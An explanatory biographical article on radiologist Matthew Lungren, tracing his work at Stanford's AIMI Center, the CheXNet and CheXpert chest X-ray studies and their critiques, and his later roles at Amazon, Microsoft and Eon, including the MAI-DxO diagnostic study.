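# Matthew Lungren: a radiologist's career in medical AI and his public views

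## Medical training, Stanford and the AIMI Center

Matthew P. Lungren is a radiologist who co-founded Stanford University's Center for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine and Imaging (the AIMI Center) and later took senior health AI posts at Microsoft. According to his current Stanford profile, *Matthew Lungren*, he teaches at the university as an adjunct professor of biomedical data science, practices part-time at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and serves as a board director and adviser to medical and life science organizations.

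Radiologists are physicians who interpret medical images such as X-rays, CT and MRI scans. Much of their output is written reports on scans that other doctors order. Interventional radiologists also treat patients, using live images to steer needles and catheters (thin tubes) through the body. The Lucile Packard Foundation for Children's Health's *Avnesh Thakor MD PhD powering a new era of image guided healing* compares those images to a GPS. Lungren did this work on children. His papers, listed in UCSF's *Matthew Lungren, MD*, cover procedures such as placing central lines in infants under 5 kg, taking liver biopsies through the jugular vein, and delivering chemotherapy through the artery that feeds a liver tumor.

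### Training, and a study of who orders scans

Lungren studied English and biology at Arizona State University. Volunteering in Albania during a humanitarian crisis turned him toward medicine, according to *Episode 66* (2024) of an American College of Radiology podcast. He also earned a master's degree in public health at the University of North Carolina. He received his MD from the University of Michigan in 2007, according to Duke's *Matthew Lungren*.

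Lungren then completed a transitional internship (general rotations before specialty training) at Oakwood Hospital, a radiology residency and an interventional radiology fellowship at Duke University, and a pediatric radiology fellowship at Cincinnati Children's Hospital. UCSF Health's *Matthew Lungren, MD, MPH* lists these stages without years, along with board certification in diagnostic and pediatric radiology.

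His research from the Duke period did not involve AI. The best-known piece concerned physician self-referral, the practice of sending patients to scanners that the referring doctor owns. *Self-referral prompts unnecessary knee MRI exams* (Yee, 2013) reports that Lungren's team studied 700 consecutive knee MRI exams of 667 patients, all interpreted by one radiology practice between January and April 2009. Two groups of orthopedic doctors in the same area had each ordered 350 of the exams, and only one group had a financial interest in the MRI equipment.

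The team then counted the negative exams, those that showed nothing wrong, because doctors who order scans on slighter suspicion will get more normal results. The group with the financial interest had 117 negative exams and the other group 88, or 33% against 25%. The headline figure, that owners' scans were "33% more likely" to be negative, is the ratio of those two counts. The absolute difference is about eight extra normal scans per hundred. Among the positive exams, the two groups' patients had about the same number of abnormalities per scan, and the doctors were alike in age, experience and training. The researchers therefore attributed the gap to a lower threshold for ordering scans among the doctors with a financial interest.

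They wrote that the result "does not prove intended overutilization for profit" and that one group might just have a more imaging-heavy style of practice. The second caveat is serious because, with only two groups, the effect of ownership can't be separated from the effects of other differences between the practices, even with more scans from both. Lungren still drew policy conclusions from the result. In an interview published as *MRIs of the Knee*, he said that his group supported restrictions on self-referral for CT and MRI, mandatory disclosure of doctors' financial ties to the equipment, and a register of machines.

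### From reports to images

Counting negative scans requires someone to go through the reports and sort them. Lungren was still doing that kind of work by hand when he joined Stanford's radiology faculty in 2014. In Lee, Lungren and Hain's 2025 podcast *Real-world healthcare AI development and deployment*, he told Peter Lee, the president of Microsoft Research, that he had wanted large datasets for population health and was labeling them himself. He imagines an onlooker today would say, "What are you doing?"

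Lungren's colleague Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist with a Stanford doctorate related to AI, took charge of information systems in the radiology department that same year, according to The Meeting Lab's *Curtis LANGLOTZ*. In 2017 Hassanpour, Langlotz, Lungren and two colleagues published a machine-learning program that classified knee MRI reports from two academic practices. They described it as a tool to estimate diagnostic yield, the share of scans that find something, which the self-referral study had also measured.

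*Deep Learning to Classify Radiology Free-Text Reports*, published in *Radiology* the same year, was a larger step. It was written by Chen, Ball and colleagues, including Langlotz, with Lungren listed last, which in medicine is usually the senior author's place. The study focused on pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung. Two radiologists read chest CT reports and marked whether each described an embolism, whether it was new or old, and where it was. An algorithm then turned every word into a vector, a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses had similar vectors. A convolutional neural network, which looks for local patterns in its input, learned from the vectors and the radiologists' marks to sort reports by itself.

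The comparison was with PeFinder, an existing open-source program for the same job. The main measure was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision P (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall R (the share of real cases that are flagged):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On reports from the home institution, the network scored 0.938 and the older program, PeFinder, scored 0.867. That difference was statistically significant, but the differences in sensitivity, specificity and accuracy were not. On reports from a second institution, the two did not differ significantly on any measure. The network was attractive more for its method than its score, because it could be trained for another disease with a different set of labels, whereas PeFinder was built for only one.

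Software that sorts radiology reports can also label scans for training imaging AI. A network that interprets scans needs many examples with the right answer attached, and radiologists' time is expensive. But hospital archives already hold years of scans, each with a report in which a radiologist has written down the answer. *Deep learning tool classifies radiology free-text reports* quotes the researchers' hope that the work "may enable large-scale CNN annotation of free text" (a CNN is a convolutional neural network).

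Lungren's later papers continued this work on the same disease. By 2019 he and his colleagues had a model that predicted the result of an embolism scan, to help doctors decide whether to order one. In 2020 they published PENet, a model for detecting clots in CT images, and then a system that combined the images with the patient's electronic record.

Lungren tells the story of the move to images differently. He credits a "complete random encounter" with Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist. At one of Ng's seminars, he heard the group discuss its results on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs used to test image recognition, and thought medicine could use this. He and Ng's group began with the chest X-ray because it is among the most common imaging exams in the world. By November 2018 they had an algorithm that could check one for several diseases in seconds, as Stanford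 HAI's *AI rivals radiologist-level X-ray screening for certain lung diseases* (2018) reported. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since Ng's group brought the expertise in images and the work on reports had already taught the radiologists the value of a labeled archive.

Lungren also treated patients throughout this period. According to Stanford's profile, he led a dedicated pediatric interventional radiology service while rising from assistant to associate professor, a post he held through 2021. However, when the program was new in 2014, and the first of its kind in the San Francisco Bay Area, AuntMinnie's *Stanford adds pediatric IR program* named another specialist, Glen Seidel, as its leader. Presumably Lungren took the lead later, or the two shared it. Lungren was there almost from the start, as Stanford Medicine Children's Health's *Posts Tagged with Matt Lundgren* attaches his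 name, misspelled, to the hospital's November 2014 announcement. He and Seidel also wrote together on central lines for small infants.

### How the AIMI Center works

Lungren says that the collaboration with Ng "actually became" the AIMI Center. The fullest account of the center is *Developing a Research Center for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Langlotz, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which Lungren co-authored. Stanford set up the center in 2018 with a small investment from the departments of radiology, pathology and medicine. Langlotz and colleagues thank the late Sam Gambhir, who had chaired radiology, as instrumental in the center's development.

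Computer scientists in other fields had open software and datasets, but privacy protections restricted access to medical records. The case for a new center was that Stanford could help address this because it had a medical school, a hospital and an engineering school on the same campus. The center started with imaging, which is why it is part of the radiology department, and later expanded to other kinds of medical data.

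The AIMI Center hires no faculty of its own. Professors keep their posts in their departments and become "affiliated" with the center, which gives them access to its money, data and students. By 2024, more than 200 professors from 20 departments had done so. In Stanford's *Academic institutions are where most of the progress will be made in* (2025), Langlotz put the number at over 250. The paid staff consists of an executive director, an IT program manager, a project manager and a half-time assistant. An executive committee meets monthly, and a separate advisory committee, which includes department chairs and hospital executives, meets two or three times a year.

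Much of the center's work is helping doctors and programmers understand each other. Lungren remembers a bright computer science student who came into his office and asked whether there was a book from which he could "just learn medicine". Lungren thinks no book would do, because the practice of medicine only sinks in during the first years when a doctor makes the decisions and "there's no one there" to turn to. To address this, the center runs a course called the Healthcare AI Bootcamp. On the first day, clinicians present a problem and the data that might solve it. Students then form teams and work on it for one or two academic quarters, for credit, which gives the clinicians programmers at no extra cost. Over 100 students have taken the course. The first project produced algorithms that identify patients at high risk of dying within a year, so that staff can talk to them about the care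 they would want. Langlotz and colleagues report that the share of patients with a plan for that care rose from 3% to over 25%. Because this figure compares results before and after the project, it includes the effect of the new team routine as well as the algorithm.

The center also gives seed grants, small sums that let researchers show an idea works before they ask a government agency for more. In 2019 it gave seven projects $75,000 each. Five of them later won National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants totaling $7.2 million, which Langlotz and colleagues call a 15:1 return. The seed grants totaled $525,000, so the ratio is closer to 14:1. The ratio also assumes that none of the five would have won NIH money without a seed grant, though strong applicants might well have. In 2021 the center raised the grants to $100,000 a year for two years, with matching money from the pathology department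 and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

The AIMI Center's infrastructure is less visible and probably matters more. The center and the medical school's technology staff helped move all of the hospital's radiology data since 2011, millions of studies, into a research archive linked to patients' electronic records. The center also helped build tools to search the archive and remove identifying details. It set up a mock reading room, with the software radiologists use at work, for reader studies, in which physicians and an algorithm interpret the same images and are scored against a reference answer.

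Langlotz recalls that when the center started in 2018, Lungren suggested opening some of the data to outsiders under a license for noncommercial use, and that the approvals took a couple of years. Both a person and a program check every item for identifying details before release. By 2024 there were 20 imaging datasets with over 384,000 images, the largest a collection of chest X-rays. Stanford AIMI now offers over 32 clinical datasets for both research and commercial use.

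The most convincing example of this work reaching patients is an algorithm that measures calcium in the heart's arteries, a sign of heart disease, on chest CT scans ordered for other reasons. In a randomized trial, researchers notified the patient and the primary care doctor when the algorithm found significant calcium, and the use of cholesterol-lowering statins went from 7% to over 50%. The trial measured prescriptions, not heart attacks, and it tested the notification as much as the algorithm. Still, few medical AI projects of that period got as far as a randomized trial. A startup has since licensed the algorithm, and US regulators have cleared it.

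Langlotz and colleagues write that most other projects face a funding gap, because funding agencies pay for new methods and hospitals pay for finished products, but hardly anyone pays to turn methods into products. After five years, the center was not yet self-sustaining, even with 16 corporate affiliates and ten spin-off companies. This is an insiders' account, since most of the authors work or used to work at Stanford, and they concede that a rigorous evaluation would require comparisons with centers built on other models.

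### Who led it

Biographies of Lungren give him different titles at the center, and its structure explains most of the discrepancy. AIMI has a faculty director, a co-director, and volunteer associate directors who are each responsible for an area such as ethics and policy. Langlotz has been the director since 2018. A Stanford Medicine report from about 2018, when the center was new, lists Lungren as an associate director, as does the biography attached to his *AI Converges on Life Science*. Coursera's *Matthew Lungren* lists him as co-director and still an associate professor, so that entry dates from 2021 or earlier.

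Later biographies tend to overstate Lungren's role at AIMI. AIMed's *Matthew Lungren, MD, MPH*, from his time at Amazon, accurately describes him as having "co-led" the center. Stanford AIMI's *Matthew Lungren, MD*, written after he had joined Microsoft's subsidiary Nuance, and ACR's 2024 biography say he "led" it. "Co-founder" is better supported, since Langlotz himself used it in 2025, though an earlier version of Stanford's profile credited Lungren only with a research program that "helped catalyze" the center.

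The two men made similar public arguments in those years. Langlotz wrote in 2017 that "radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't." Lungren, asked around 2018 whether his colleagues should fear for their jobs, said that people at the center tried to think less about their own specialty than about patients, such as someone in a rural emergency room with no radiologist available. Lungren took a sabbatical in 2021 and then left the faculty for industry, but he and Langlotz have continued to publish together. In their 2024 paper on the center, Lungren declared his employment at Microsoft, which was also the cloud partner for the center's open data.

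## Did the chest X-ray systems match radiologists?

The chest X-ray systems from Lungren's collaboration with Andrew Ng's group mostly matched radiologists on selected images and a fixed list of findings, but pneumonia was one of their weaker cases. In November 2017 Ng tweeted that "we can now diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays better than radiologists" and asked whether radiologists should worry about their jobs, according to the trade magazine Practical Patient Care. The tweet was about CheXNet, an early product of the collaboration. Over the next four years the same researchers published a larger reader study, a new dataset and a test on another hospital's images.

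According to Kubota (2017), in *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists*, Ng's Machine Learning Group started work as soon as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released 112,120 chest X-rays on September 26, 2017. Graduate students Pranav Rajpurkar and Jeremy Irvin were the lead authors. Lungren worked with the group to have four Stanford radiologists label 420 of the images, which became the test. Within a week the algorithm beat earlier programs on 10 of the dataset's 14 conditions, and the paper was online seven weeks after the release. Lungren's role later grew. He is listed last on the 2018 follow-up, and the 2019 dataset paper lists him and Ng as equal contributors.

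### CheXNet and CheXNeXt

In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) started with a 121-layer convolutional network already trained to recognize everyday photographs. They trained it further on 98,637 of the NIH images, each shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, to output a probability of pneumonia. The training labels came from software that sorted the radiologists' written reports, much like the software Lungren had worked on for CT scans.

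The four radiologists had between 4 and 28 years of experience. Like the network, they saw only a single frontal image per patient, with no history, earlier scans or side view. Nobody knew for certain which patients had pneumonia, so the researchers scored each radiologist against the majority vote of the other three.

The final version of the paper compares F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Suppose 20 of 100 X-rays show pneumonia, and a reader flags 25 and is right about 15 of them. Precision is 15/25, or 0.60, and recall is 15/20, or 0.75. The F1 score is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67.

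CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. Both scores are well below that of the reader in the example, mainly because radiologists often disagree about pneumonia and the answers counted as correct here were other radiologists' opinions. The score measures agreement with colleagues more than correct diagnosis. One of the four radiologists scored 0.442, slightly above the network. Gichoya and Borstelmann point out in *Will the computer see you now?* that this was the panel's only chest specialist. CheXNet therefore beat the average of a small panel and roughly tied with its best member, which is a good result for seven weeks' work but doesn't quite support Ng's claim on Twitter.

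The follow-up, CheXNeXt, was a better study. In *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2018) tested all 14 conditions and recruited nine radiologists, six board-certified and three in training, from three institutions. Three separate chest specialists supplied the reference answers by majority vote. The test again had 420 NIH images, picked so that every condition had at least 50 cases according to the original labels.

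The measure this time was the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a reader ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The radiologists and the algorithm differed significantly on four conditions, and pneumonia was not among them:

| Condition | Radiologists | CheXNeXt | Significantly better |
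|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.808 | 0.862 | CheXNeXt |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.888 | 0.831 | Radiologists |
| Emphysema | 0.911 | 0.704 | Radiologists |
| Hiatal hernia | 0.985 | 0.851 | Radiologists |
| Pneumonia | 0.823 | 0.851 | Neither |

Rajpurkar and colleagues counted the ten conditions without a significant difference as matches and concluded that the algorithm had reached radiologist level on 11 of 14. That is generous, because failing to find a difference isn't evidence that two readers are equally good, especially with so few cases. For pneumonia, the corrected confidence interval ran from 0.087 in the radiologists' favor to 0.125 in the algorithm's. For fibrosis (lung scarring), the algorithm could have been worse by almost 0.2.

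The algorithm may have done worse on hernia because it was the rarest label in the training data, and on emphysema because it inflates both lungs evenly, leaving no local spot for a network to find. The radiologists caught 49.5% of masses, compared with 75.4% for the algorithm, partly because they had often labeled masses as nodules (smaller lumps). When the researchers merged the two labels, the radiologists caught 66.7% and the algorithm 72.3%.

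CheXNeXt's clearest advantage was speed. It labeled the 420 images in a minute and a half, and the radiologists took four hours on average.

### Were the labels any good?

On January 24, 2018, about 150 people joined an online journal club on CheXNet, and most of the paper's authors attended. The critics on the panel included Luke Oakden-Rayner, an Australian radiologist who works on deep learning. He had looked at several hundred NIH images himself and, according to Gichoya and Borstelmann, found the labels about 50% accurate overall and only 30–40% accurate for pneumonia. Jeremy Howard, a deep learning educator on the same panel, put the pneumonia figure at 60%. Both pneumonia figures are well below the accuracy of over 90% that the dataset's makers claimed for mining the reports.

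Part of the trouble is that radiologists write reports to inform the doctor who ordered the scan, not to describe everything in the image. A patient in intensive care may have a breathing tube, a central line and a chest drain, and the report may say only that the lines and tubes are stable. Software can then easily label the image as normal. Several of the labels also overlap. Pneumonia, consolidation, infiltration and atelectasis can look alike on an X-ray, and radiologists use some of the words interchangeably. Doctors diagnose pneumonia from fever, cough and blood tests as well as the image, so Oakden-Rayner asked whether the label meant that the patient had pneumonia or that the X-ray looked like pneumonia.

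Rajpurkar replied that most of these concerns "become invalid" because Stanford radiologists had labeled the test images by hand. Irvin added that CheXNet was evidence that a network can learn something useful from noisy labels. I think the reply answers one objection but not another. If the test labels are sound, bad training labels can't inflate the score, and the network did well despite them. But careful test labels don't settle what "pneumonia" means when the readers have no clinical information.

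They also don't reveal when a network gets the right answer for the wrong reason. Most of the NIH images labeled with pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung, show a chest drain, the treatment for it. A network can learn to find the drain. It will then score well on test images from the same hospital, where the patients have drains too, but fail on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis. In one example from the CheXNeXt paper, the algorithm correctly detected pneumothorax in a patient with two drains, but its heat map (a display of the areas that most influenced it) was centered on a drain.

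Oakden-Rayner later set out the problem formally in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), a visual check of two large public datasets for wrong labels and subtler faults. Early versions of the CheXNet paper had scored the radiologists unfairly, and he praised the Stanford group for patiently discussing the flaw and fixing it.

### Would they work at another hospital?

Two weeks before *PLoS Medicine* published CheXNeXt, it published the most serious challenge to this line of work. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the CheXNet model and tested it on 158,323 X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Testing a model on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data, as they did, is called external validation.

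A model trained at the NIH had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. A model trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 there and 0.717 at the NIH. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but the Indiana data had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to detect a moderate drop.

The more worrying result came from training a model on both hospitals together. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on a mixed test set from the two, but only 0.815 in Indiana. Even the 0.931 greatly overstated how well the model detected pneumonia within either hospital. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. It did so well on the mixture because 34% of Mount Sinai's images carried a pneumonia label, against about 1% of the NIH's, so telling the hospitals apart made the label much easier to predict. Zech and colleagues checked this by ranking patients only by their hospital,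 which gave an AUC of 0.861.

A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was correct for over 99.9% of images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. It relied partly on the metal marker that technicians place in the corner to show left and right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own.

To test whether this caused the failures, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. With equal rates, the model scored 0.739 on the two training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When they drew almost all the pneumonia cases from Mount Sinai, the score on the training hospitals rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. I find this experiment more convincing than the simple comparison between hospitals, where the labels also differed. Mount Sinai's software labeled pneumonia as present even when the radiologist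 had only raised it as a possibility.

### The group's answer: CheXpert and CheXternal

To make better data, the Stanford researchers next released *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019), a set of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 Stanford patients, with a new program to label the X-rays from their radiology reports.

The program looked for mentions of 14 findings and sorted each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. The uncertain category matters because radiologists often hedge. If a report says "cannot exclude pneumothorax", a program that treats "exclude" as a denial will record that the patient has no pneumothorax. On 1,000 Stanford reports that two radiologists had labeled by hand, the new program scored an F1 of 0.817 at recognizing uncertain mentions of pneumonia, compared with 0.250 for the method behind the NIH labels. The new program had the advantage of being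 built on Stanford's own reports, but the gap is very large.

In the training data, 8.3% of studies were labeled uncertain for pneumonia and only 2.4% were labeled positive. Labeling every report yes or no had hidden most of this uncertainty.

Irvin and colleagues then tried several ways to train on uncertain labels, such as ignoring them, counting them all as positive, or treating "uncertain" as a separate class. No method was best for every condition. Counting them as positive raised the AUC for atelectasis from 0.818 to 0.858 but lowered it for consolidation from 0.938 to 0.899. These figures come from only 200 studies, and the confidence intervals overlap, so it is uncertain which method is best for any one condition.

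The main comparison with humans used 500 studies. Five radiologists set the reference answer, and three others were compared with the model. The model's curve lay above all three on cardiomegaly, edema (fluid in the lungs) and pleural effusion (fluid around them). In the paper published two months earlier, CheXNeXt had done clearly worse than radiologists on cardiomegaly, though on different images. The other two conditions compared were atelectasis and consolidation. Pneumonia, the disease that started the argument, was not included.

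CheXpert also became a public competition, which gave the group other people's models to test. *CheXternal* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) tested eight of them, without retraining, on a task made harder in two ways. It scored the models by Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes account of true and false positives and true and false negatives. An MCC of 1 means every answer is right, and 0 means the model does no better than guessing.

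One test used smartphone photos of X-rays on a computer screen, since a doctor in a clinic with little equipment might send an image that way. All eight models did significantly worse on the photos, and their average score fell from 0.570 to 0.534. Three were then significantly worse than radiologists, though the radiologists saw the original images. The models' scores fell most on cardiomegaly, but they trailed the radiologists most on pleural effusion, where seven of the eight were significantly worse.

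The other test used 420 X-rays from the NIH, on which the models averaged 0.578 and the radiologists 0.537. Five models were significantly better than the radiologists and none was significantly worse. Rajpurkar and colleagues noted that this differed from the findings of Zech's team, and suggested that larger and better datasets had made models more robust.

The study by Zech and colleagues and CheXternal hardly overlap. The first tested models on pneumonia, and the second tested them on the five CheXpert conditions. The worst failure in the earlier study came from pooling data from hospitals with very different rates of disease. The CheXpert dataset comes from one hospital, so models trained on it had no such difference to rely on.

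Comparing the models with radiologists is an improvement because it helps separate a weaker model from a harder set of images. On cardiomegaly, the models fell from 0.643 at Stanford to 0.517 at the NIH, but the radiologists also fell, from 0.566 to 0.492, so harder images may explain part of the drop. The models still fell further, and their lead shrank from 0.077 to a statistically insignificant 0.025. Some of what they had learned about enlarged hearts was probably specific to Stanford. The study was also retrospective, as its authors say, and tested the models at only one other hospital.

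By 2022 Lungren was writing papers with Oakden-Rayner, his group's best-known critic. UCSF's list of his publications includes a validation and "algorithmic audit" of a system that detects hip fractures in emergency patients, with Oakden-Rayner as first author. Such an audit looks for the types of patients on whom a model fails, which an average score can hide. The two also worked with Judy Gichoya, who had co-written the account of the 2018 journal club, on a study of AI's ability to recognize a patient's race from medical images. Zech's team had raised a similar concern, that networks pick up facts about a patient other than the disease.

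### Does AI help the physician who uses it?

The comparisons above all tested AI systems against physicians, but hospitals are more likely to use assistive AI, which advises a physician who then decides. An accurate system doesn't guarantee better decisions, because the physician may overrule it when it is right or follow it when it is wrong.

Lungren's group had turned to this question by 2020 with CheXaid, a deep learning assistant for physicians diagnosing tuberculosis from chest X-rays in patients with HIV. These patients' X-rays are hard for anyone to read. Oakden-Rayner had explained at the journal club, when discussing pneumonia, that an infection may leave little trace on the film when the immune system is weak.

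The study with the strongest design tested an algorithm for estimating skeletal age, a measure of how mature a child's bones are. Eng and colleagues, including Lungren, published this randomized controlled trial in *Radiology* in 2021. It ran at several centers and was prospective, meaning that it followed new cases instead of using stored ones. Radiologists performed better with the algorithm's help. Randomization makes this better evidence of a benefit than any of the chest X-ray comparisons, but the task is narrow. The radiologist estimates a single number, while a chest X-ray can show many abnormalities at once or none.

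It is still an open question whether chest X-ray systems match radiologists. In a 2023 paper they co-wrote, Lungren and Rajpurkar analyzed real-world interactions between radiologists and AI and tried to predict when the two would disagree. In 2025 they and Langlotz co-authored a dataset, led by Moehring, for studying how radiologists and AI work together.

The older disputes haven't gone away either. Much of the research on chest X-ray AI still relies on CheXpert and the NIH collection, now known as ChestX-ray14, along with their machine-made labels. Models that score well at the hospital that supplied their training data still often do worse elsewhere. The networks of 2017 to 2021 are out of date, though. They could only select findings from a fixed list, and by 2025 Lungren was co-writing papers on models that handle both images and text, work that grew out of his years at Microsoft.

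## From Amazon and Microsoft to company boards

After leaving Stanford's full-time faculty in 2021, Lungren spent about half a year at Amazon and then at least three years at Microsoft. The earliest dates below come from The Org's online career listing, *Matthew Lungren M.D., Mph*, and the later ones come from the titles that podcasts and employers used for him.

| When | Post |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Sabbatical; visiting scientist at Microsoft Health Futures, a research lab |
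| January to July 2022 | Principal for clinical AI and machine learning, Amazon Web Services |
| From about mid-2022 | Chief medical information officer, Nuance (a Microsoft subsidiary) |
| July 2022 or later | Chief data science officer, Microsoft Health and Life Sciences |
| By April 2025 | Chief scientific officer, Microsoft Health and Life Sciences |
| Later, ending by mid-2026 | AI technical advisor, Office of the CTO (chief technology officer), Microsoft |

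Lungren worked in business development for clinical machine learning at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm, according to Stanford Medicine. He held the job briefly, and had been a visiting scientist at Microsoft before it. Stanford's current profile doesn't mention Amazon, and another version of his biography goes straight from the sabbatical to Microsoft, but Microsoft's staff page includes the Amazon job.

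The sources also conflict over his first Microsoft title. The Org lists him as chief data science officer from July 2022 and doesn't mention Nuance, whose speech recognition software doctors use to dictate notes. But Stanford AIMI lists him as Nuance's chief medical information officer after his time at Amazon, and Radiology Business covered his move to Nuance when Microsoft already owned it. He most likely joined Microsoft through Nuance in mid-2022, and The Org probably applied a later title to the whole period. By April 3, 2025, Microsoft Research's *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited* (2025) had introduced him as chief scientific officer.

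### Leaving Microsoft

By June 2026, Stanford's profile referred to Lungren's Microsoft posts in the past tense. Eon (2026), a health technology company, did the same when it announced on August 19 that he had joined its board. Neither gives a date or reason for his departure. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu et al., 2025), a Microsoft paper from September, still lists him among the company's authors, so he probably left between then and June 2026. That range is rough, because papers often list the employer for whom an author did the work.

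Some pages still present him as a current employee, including Microsoft's *Matthew Lungren, MD, MPH posts* and his speaker page for the technology trade show CES. Both call him chief scientific officer, a post he held before his advisory one, so they are probably out of date.

At Stanford he now co-teaches a course called Generative AI and Medicine. At UCSF he is a clinical associate professor and practices interventional radiology.

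Eon helps health systems follow up on incidental findings, which are abnormalities that appear on a scan ordered for another reason. A CT scan after a car accident might show a small lump in the lung, and the patient may never hear about it if nobody follows up. Eon's software searches radiology reports for such findings and tracks each patient until the follow-up is complete, while its staff contact patients and coordinate their care. Lungren's early research at Stanford also used software to sort radiology reports. Eon says it has analyzed more than 500 million reports and serves more than 75 health systems. In the announcement, Lungren credits the company with moving AI "beyond detection and into outcomes at scale", but the announcement has no figures on cancers found earlier or lives saved.

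Stanford's profile doesn't name any of Lungren's boards or advisory posts. The Org lists advisory roles at two companies, Cortex and Elevens.ai, but it also still lists him as Microsoft's chief data science officer, so the advisory roles may have ended too.

### The healthcare agent orchestrator

The Microsoft product that Lungren has explained most fully in public is the healthcare agent orchestrator, which coordinates several AI programs working on one patient's case. He and four colleagues, including Carlson, describe it in the company podcast *Collaborators*. It was first used to prepare for tumor boards, meetings at which cancer specialists discuss a patient and recommend the next treatment. Someone has to go through the patient's whole record before the meeting, often outside working hours.

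A doctor uses the orchestrator by typing a request into a Microsoft Teams group chat, which may also include human colleagues. The doctor can address a particular agent by name or let the orchestrator choose. Depending on its task, each agent combines a general language model, such as GPT-4o, with a specialist model for X-rays or pathology slides, medical guidelines, the patient's record, or ordinary software. One agent arranges the record as a timeline whose entries link to the original notes. Another looks for clinical trials the patient could join. The agents share a memory, so one can use another's results. The system can also turn the discussion into a Word document or a PowerPoint presentation. Hospitals and software companies can add their own agents.

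Lungren says the team first approached this as research, wondering what new diagnoses or insights the agents might produce. The timeline impressed doctors most, though it "doesn't sound like a really interesting research paper". Asked what such agents would do within three years, he predicted that they would save a great deal of time before they saved many lives.

This is a modest claim for a company podcast, but the podcast contains little evidence even for the time savings. The only result is for trial matching. Will Guyman, a Microsoft product manager, says that work at the hospital group Providence showed the agent could double the match rate, but he doesn't say what the rate was before or how many matches were wrong. The timeline also needs testing for omissions, because a doctor can check an entry by following its link but can't find a missed biopsy report that way.

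Accounts of Lungren's role come from biographies that he or his employers probably supplied. Stanford's other profile says that he "founded and led cross-company teams" that brought medical AI models and agents into production, and that he led Microsoft's health partnerships with OpenAI. Eon also credits him with leading such teams. The podcast describes a more collective effort, in which Microsoft Research supplied much of the technology and the product group packaged it for developers.

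That process has become very fast. Jonathan Carlson, who runs Health Futures, says Microsoft has released models to developers on the same day it published the papers about them, and that peer review now takes longer than making the product. Developers can therefore build on a medical model before outside experts have reviewed the evidence for it, which makes it more important to know what the test scores mean. Guyman says in the same conversation that language models can beat doctors on multiple-choice licensing questions, but that "real medicine we know is messier".

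### MAI-DxO and the hardest cases

Lungren has co-authored papers that support opposing views on whether a high-scoring model is ready for patients. The optimistic example is the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). In June 2025, King and Nori announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that it had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of very difficult cases, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians.

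*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the research behind the announcement. Lungren is the tenth of its 15 authors and isn't one of the six who share first authorship, so he contributed to the work but wasn't its main developer.

Nori and colleagues wanted a test closer to medical practice than an exam question, which gives all the facts at once. They took 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) had published between 2017 and 2025 and turned each into an interactive exercise. The player, a doctor or an AI system, starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it. If the player orders a test that the real patient never had, the Gatekeeper makes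 up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the player was on the wrong track. A second model, the Judge, grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. The exercise also adds up the estimated price of the tests, plus $300 for each visit.

MAI-DxO prompts an existing language model to play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one looks for cheaper options, and one checks for errors. In one case, a patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model alone treated antibiotic poisoning as a likely cause, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With the five roles, the system asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

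The human participants were 21 generalist physicians from the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience. They worked on the 56 most recent cases, while the AI results below cover all 304.

| Player | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
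| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Nearly all of the lead over the physicians came from o3 itself. Adding the five roles raised its accuracy by about three points, which was not statistically significant, and only the combined panels did significantly better than o3 alone. For o3, the roles mostly saved money. They raised accuracy more for weaker models, and the average gain across models was 11 points.

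The physicians were also at a disadvantage. Nori and colleagues barred them from search engines, because the cases are online, and from all other online medical sources. In practice, a family doctor would look things up and refer such a patient to a specialist. Even so, the best of the 21 physicians got only 41% right, so the cases were hard.

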